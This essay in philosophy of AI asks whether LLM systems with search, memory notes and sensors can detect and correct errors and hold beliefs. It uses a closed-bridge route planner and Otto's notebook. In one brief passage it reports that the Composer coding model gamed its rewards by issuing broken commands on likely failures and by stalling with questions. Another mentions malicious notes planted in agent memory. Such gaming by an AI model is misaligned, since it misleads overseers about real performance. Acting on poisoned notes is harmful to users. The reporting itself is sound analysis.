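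Live answerability requires a connection to the world that is working now. For example, if a council closes a bridge after a model's training ends, past corrections can't help, and the news has to reach the model through a search, a sensor or a person. The case of Izzy, who has known the world only through a text screen, shows how live answerability differs from reference. His words may refer to the same things as ours, but he can discover only the mistakes that show up on his screen.

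A live connection may also be brief. If a user points out an error and the system revises its answer, Reynolds counts that as correction for that conversation. The next conversation starts with the same weights and the same error, unless saved notes carry the correction over.

### Five conditions for correcting a new error

A system has corrective control over some subject, according to Reynolds, if it can detect a new error about that subject and repair it. He sets five conditions:

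1. **Access to the target.** Changes in the subject reach the system.
2. **Detectability.** The system can register a mismatch by comparing its output with some standard.
3. **An independent check.** The signal that reveals the error doesn't just repeat it.
4. **Attribution.** The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
5. **Effective uptake.** The system can change its output for the better, and soon enough to matter.

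All five conditions have to lie along one connected path. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that compares its readings with a reference standard. The monitor raises a correct alert each time the thermometer drifts, and the people in charge ignore every alert. The first four conditions hold, but the readings stay wrong.

The independence of a check is something researchers can measure. Reynolds proposes counting how often the checker repeats the system's error when the system is wrong:

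$$\text{overlap} = P(\text{checker repeats the error} \mid \text{system is wrong})$$

Suppose a route planner gives 1,000 answers about road closures and 100 are wrong. A checker that reads the same out-of-date web pages might repeat 95 of the errors, an overlap of 0.95, and catch the other five. A checker that uses traffic sensors might repeat ten and catch 90. It could also flag correct answers as wrong, so Reynolds would count false alarms as well. If it flagged 2% of the 900 correct answers, there would be 18 false alarms.

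Reynolds gives an account of correction, not of belief, and he notes that the system he describes need not be a thinking subject. A heating system with a good backup thermometer could meet all five conditions for the temperature of a room. The woman raised on false books, by contrast, believed in Middle Island even though nothing in her house could have corrected her. Corrective control bears on belief because most accounts expect a believer to respond to evidence, and the five conditions identify which evidence could lead to a correction.

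The table applies the conditions to six kinds of system. Reynolds discusses most of these systems but doesn't grade them on each condition, so the entries extend his remarks to typical cases.

| | Access | Detectability | Independent check | Attribution | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Recent records, if the index is current | Good if the model compares the page with its answer | Good if the page has a separate origin | Usually good, since a page names its subject | Within the conversation |
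| Memory store | Only what went into the notes | Poor without a newer source | None from rereading a note | Poor if the note omits its origin | Lasting, if the corrected note loads |
| Code run and tested | The program's behaviour, where tests cover it | Strong, since tests fail | Weaker if the model also wrote the tests | Good with a precise error message | Strong, if the model revises and reruns |
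| Training on checkable rewards | Tasks the checker covers, during training | Strong during training | Good if the checker is accurate | Often coarse, such as one score per answer | Changes the weights, then stops |
| Camera input | Whatever is in view | Good if the system compares picture and claim | Good against text, poor against camera faults | Good for visible things | None, unless the picture can change the plan |
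| Robot | What it can see, touch and move | Strong when an action fails | Good, since failure doesn't depend on its words | Good for a broken glass, poor for a delayed failure | Strong, if it can try again |

Training on checkable rewards is the easiest of these to misjudge. Developers have a model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as proofs or coding exercises, and adjust the weights according to the result. During training, this process can meet all five conditions. The finished model keeps the benefit of the corrections but has no checker. In Reynolds's example, a model that learned arithmetic this way still can't check whether today's figure is right.

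A camera or a body helps with only some errors. Reynolds expects image input to reduce mistakes about which objects are present but to help little with questions that need a calibrated measurement. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a system can learn causes and effects without a body, provided it can act in an environment with consistent rules and observe the results. Their example is an agent that tries to earn money online and tracks which methods work. That seems right for facts the agent can confirm online, such as whether a payment arrived. But it can't confirm online that a bridge is closed, because even if every website lists it as closed, they could all be wrong.

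Reynolds also proposes testing his framework by giving a medical system a search tool and a measuring instrument, then asking it questions that published guidelines answer and questions that depend on a patient's present condition. He predicts that search will help mainly with the first kind of question and the instrument mainly with the second. He concedes that anyone who thinks systems simply do better with more relevant information would predict the same result. So far, he has tried his analysis only on simulated data.

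### After the Tarnwick bridge reopens

Suppose the council reopens the bridge on a Monday and updates its website that morning. The route planner runs a search on Tuesday, but the search engine last copied the council's page on Sunday. The planner finds the old notice, cites it correctly and sends the ambulance round by Mill Lane. It used the page properly, but access failed because the search didn't return the news of the reopening. Reynolds calls retrieval like this decorative. Searching again won't help until the search engine copies the updated page.

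A memory note can make the error last longer. During the closure, the planner saved the line "Tarnwick bridge closed, use Mill Lane", and its software loads that line every morning. The planner can't tell from rereading the note that it is out of date. Its records of weeks of successful trips by Mill Lane seem to confirm the note, but those trips would have succeeded whether or not the bridge was open. If a driver mentions that she has just crossed the bridge, the planner may correct its answer to her, but unless it also changes the note, it will be wrong again the next day.

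Unlike the web page and the note, a traffic sensor on the bridge provides independent evidence. It counts 40 vehicles in ten minutes while the other two sources both read "closed". This doesn't prove that the bridge is open, because the vehicles might belong to a repair crew, or somebody might have attached the sensor to the wrong bridge. A planner would be equally careless to ignore the sensor or to switch routes after a single odd reading. A sensible planner would check whether the count looked like ordinary traffic, or ask someone.

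### What assistants with search get wrong

How well search connects a system to outside information depends partly on whether the system represents its sources correctly. EBU (2025), a press release from the European Broadcasting Union about AI assistants and news, reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. About 20% had major accuracy errors, including outdated information, and 45% had at least one significant problem. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The models behind these assistants have since changed, so the figures describe mid-2025 better than today.

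Later results suggest that answers can become more accurate while becoming harder to verify from their sources. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an analysis of 4,326 searches by the AI start-up Oumi for the *New York Times*. AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, were right 85% of the time with the Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct summaries that readers couldn't verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. By these figures, the share of all summaries that were both right and verifiable fell from about 54% to 40%.

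Google says the study has "serious holes". Oumi used one AI model to judge whether a summary was correct and another to judge whether the cited pages supported each sentence, then adjusted the totals using a sample that people had checked. If the figures are roughly right, many correct summaries drew little on the linked pages. They may have come from the model's weights, or from pages that Google didn't link. Either way, someone who later learned that a linked page was wrong couldn't tell whether the summary depended on it.

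For Reynolds, a person who checks an answer can count as part of the system for that answer. But people seldom check. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact came close to testing live answerability. From February 2026, its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about false claims shortly before and again after publishing an article debunking each claim. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Several systems accepted an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Once the article was out, Grok and one Gemini model answered correctly. Corrected answers often cited the fact check, but some answers were still wrong after publication. So a new correction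 can reach these systems within days, but not reliably. The corrected answers also don't show that a system weighed the evidence, since one that repeated whatever it had found most recently would have improved too.

Chatbots can give different answers from day to day even when the facts have not changed. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were generally right and resisted well-known falsehoods, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results. But on 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. On some days several chatbots correctly answered that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, and on other days they answered 2022.

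A person who gave the right year on Sunday and the wrong one on Monday would seem not to have a settled belief about it. A chatbot may do this because it searched on one day and answered from its weights on the other. In one of its errors, by contrast, Gemini found and used good evidence but reasoned wrongly about dates. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain by small boat in the first half of the year, it took a total of 14,526 up to 1 August, subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, and answered 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the people who had arrived on 1 August.

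Chatbots did better with recent propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that the American broadcaster wrote with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Each contained a false story that China, Iran or Russia had begun to spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time and outperformed ordinary search engines. All of them rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. The stories were so recent that training alone is unlikely to explain much of this success. The chatbots were probably finding reports that contradicted the propaganda and giving them more weight.

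### Notes that outlast their evidence

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes persistent memory as changing a model's task from recall to recognition. Software keeps saved notes up to date, selects a few relevant ones and places them in the context. The model interprets these notes and no longer has to produce an old fact from its weights. A system with a good store can therefore act on facts its network never learned, but it depends heavily on the software's selection of notes.

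*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) lists the usual faults of this arrangement: summaries that omit something essential, long histories that distract the model, and stores that preserve incorrect or malicious information. OpenAI gives the mild example of a system that kept suggesting food in Singapore to a user who had flown home. A malicious note is more serious because it keeps misleading the system after the attack is over. If somebody adds "the Mill Lane crossing has collapsed" to the planner's files, every later session starts from that claim.

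Stored experience can also help. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested models that kept the same weights but could draw on a store built from feedback received during use. On one task, Mistral Large failed all four attempts without the store and succeeded in three with it. On many other tasks, it failed every attempt with or without the store. A note about a past mistake is useful only if the system recognises that the present case resembles the earlier one.

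### Repairing errors after a test

When a program fails a test, the coding agent that wrote it receives the result within seconds. Filbry and colleagues' tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how much running its own code can help a model.

In an experiment from November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities let a model with 27 billion weights try to repair itself, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). They gave the model access to its weights and to its graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. It could change some of the weights directly and run the altered version up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing the change. In eight sessions, it submitted three changes and withdrew five. The best change raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4.0 points, and the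 third made no clear difference.

The five withdrawn repairs are as relevant here as the gains, because a system that responds to evidence should abandon a repair that didn't work. The result also depended on the model's size, as three smaller versions either made no change or damaged themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so improvements did not carry over to the next.

A separate checker can catch what the acting model misses. Reynolds describes a coding agent from Anthropic with a classifier that checks every action the agent proposes and blocks any it judges to be destructive, irreversible or outside the agent's working area. The system can therefore both detect a bad action and stop it. Nobody has measured how often the classifier makes the same mistakes as the agent. The classifier also checks only for safety, so it would let through a harmless program built on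 a false assumption.

### Learning from use

Most deployed models learn nothing lasting from the people who use them. Changing the weights safely is difficult because, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, new learning tends to overwrite old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that real-world interactions mostly supply text, such as an error message or a description of what happened, and rarely a score to train on.

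At least one system is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor retrain its model, Composer, on users' reactions. Their software turns billions of tokens of interactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. The new version must pass a set of tests before release. One cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

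Composer's experience therefore changes Composer, which answers the objection that errors in use have no effect on the network. Suppose a popular code library renames a function. Edits that use the old name will fail, users will remove them, and training could make the new name more likely. But this correction depends on which edits users accept, and users sometimes keep faulty code. Composer also learned to raise its rewards without doing better work. At first the software discarded examples in which Composer had issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Composer learned readily from its rewards throughout, and in both cases engineers noticed the problem and changed the rewards to keep that learning directed at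 useful code.

Other methods are still being researched. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a stream of situations that each occurred only once. Updating the weights carried over better to later situations, and caused less forgetting, than keeping the experience in the context. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes that a model should periodically stop taking input and move what it has recently learned into its long-term weights. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the method gives new facts their own fresh weights, so that they don't overwrite old ones, and then trains the model on examples it generates itself. In one test, the model learned a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones. Google had published the method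 by November 2026 but had not put it into a product.

It is doubtful that belief needs any of this. Dwarkesh's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* raises the possibility that a long enough context could hold six months of experience, which would make changes to the weights unnecessary. Ma and Narayanan define learning from experience as changing one's internal or external states in pursuit of a goal, so a system that rewrites its own files would count as learning. If they are right, the planner can learn that the bridge has reopened by correcting a note, but it remains unclear whether the learner is the model alone or the model together with its notes.

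### Which entity would believe it

Smolin and Wilder list three candidates for what holds the beliefs: the model with its fixed weights, a single run of the model with a particular context, and a persona the model adopts. They suggest comparing how well answers agree within each. Their experiment with branching lines of reasoning gives some support to the single run, because a model's estimates depended partly on the preceding reasoning. But estimates from one line of reasoning still predicted decisions made after another fairly well, so a large part of what a run "thinks" comes from the weights all runs share.

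The weights are a poor candidate for what holds beliefs about news such as the bridge closure. The same model may be running in thousands of conversations at once, with the old notice pasted into one and the announcement of the reopening pasted into another. If the weights held the beliefs, they would believe both that the bridge is closed and that it is open, though neither text has changed them. Attributing the beliefs to each conversation avoids this problem, but the beliefs then end when the conversation does. A persona, such as a cautious dispatcher that the operator's instructions create each morning, could last longer. Attributing beliefs to the persona explains stable attitudes well, such as a reluctance to trust rumours, but it explains less about the bridge, because each morning's dispatcher learns of the closure only from the text the software loads.

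The remaining candidate is the whole system, including its files and sensors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can have abilities its bare model lacks. It gives the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which models failed to coordinate until the software around them added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. A belief could likewise belong to the system without belonging to any one part. The best-known argument for such a belief concerns a man with a notebook.

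### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

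"The Extended Mind" adds a twin who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook's contents explain why he and Otto act differently. Two copies of the Tarnwick planner with identical weights could differ in the same way. If one copy's file reads "closed" and the other's reads "open", they send ambulances along different roads.

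Clark and Chalmers give four conditions that make Otto's notebook such a clear case. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. Its information is directly available without difficulty. He automatically endorses what he reads there. The information is there because he consciously endorsed it at some time in the past. They think the last condition is debatable, since people might acquire beliefs without ever consciously endorsing them.

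A file that software loads at the start of every session meets the first two conditions well. A large store that the model must decide to search meets them less well, because the model may plan a route without searching it. The web does worse still, and Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions for most people. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) adds the requirement that the store be fast. It treats a store that answers in about a tenth of a millisecond as eligible to be part of an agent's working memory, and one that takes 110 milliseconds across a network as an outside tool. Clark and Chalmers's example of Lucy is a reason not to give speed much weight, because she still believes what her biological memory contains even though its connection to the rest of her mind is slow.

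The condition about past endorsement is hard to apply to the planner. The planner may have saved the note in an earlier session because a user mentioned the closure in passing, and no one knows whether a model consciously endorses anything. If the condition requires only that the system assessed the claim before saving it, a carefully designed system could meet it, but many current ones would not.

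The obvious reply to Clark and Chalmers is that until Otto looks in his notebook, he believes only that the museum's address is in it. A sceptic may likewise say that the planner doesn't believe that the bridge is closed and only reads a file that records the closure. The philosopher Gertler calls the claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain the more contentious part of Clark and Chalmers's argument.

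Clark and Chalmers answer that this way of explaining Otto takes "one step too many". He uses the notebook all day, so explaining each of his actions would require an extra clause about what the notebook contains and where to find it. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believes her memory contains an address. Clark and Chalmers also deny that reading the notebook has to count as perceiving something outside the system, since whether the notebook is outside is the point in dispute. This objection is stronger for a language model than for Otto. Otto needs his eyes to read his notes but not to remember his childhood, whereas everything a model takes in during a conversation, including saved notes, arrives as tokens in the context.

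How well "it consulted its notes" explains the planner's route depends on how the planner uses those notes. If it always acts on a note reading "closed", mentioning the file adds nothing to the explanation. If it checks the note's date, finds it old and searches for something newer, the explanation has to mention the file, and "it consulted its notes" is the better description. Researchers could test which it does by giving the planner the same note with different dates and authors and seeing whether its routes change.

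This creates a tension between Otto's conditions and Reynolds's. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises it about people who use chatbots. Otto doesn't check the facts in his notebook, but people should check what a chatbot tells them, so a chatbot used properly is something they consult, not an extension of their minds. A planner that never checked its notes would be more like Otto, but it would also keep avoiding a bridge that was open. The tension is reduced because endorsing a note automatically doesn't rule out correcting it later. If Otto reached 53rd Street and found a car park, he would cross out the entry. A planner could likewise rely on its note without checking it until the traffic sensor contradicted it, and then rewrite the file.

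Even with better notes, the planner would differ from Otto in one way. Nobody doubts that Otto has beliefs, desires and a life apart from his notebook, so Clark and Chalmers need only show that one more belief is his. With the planner, part of the dispute is whether there is any believer for the notes to belong to. Clark and Chalmers hold that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays. Someone who accepts that can look for the role in the system as a whole, but someone who thinks there must first be a believer will say that the planner is no more a believer than a notebook is.

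The planner also differs from Otto and his notebook in that its operator can replace the model with a newer one from another company and keep the files. The next morning, ambulances still go by Mill Lane, for the same recorded reason. If the belief belongs to the whole system, it has survived the change, much as Otto's belief survives when he copies his notes into a new book. If it belongs to the weights, the old model's belief is gone, and the new model has acquired the same belief by reading the files.
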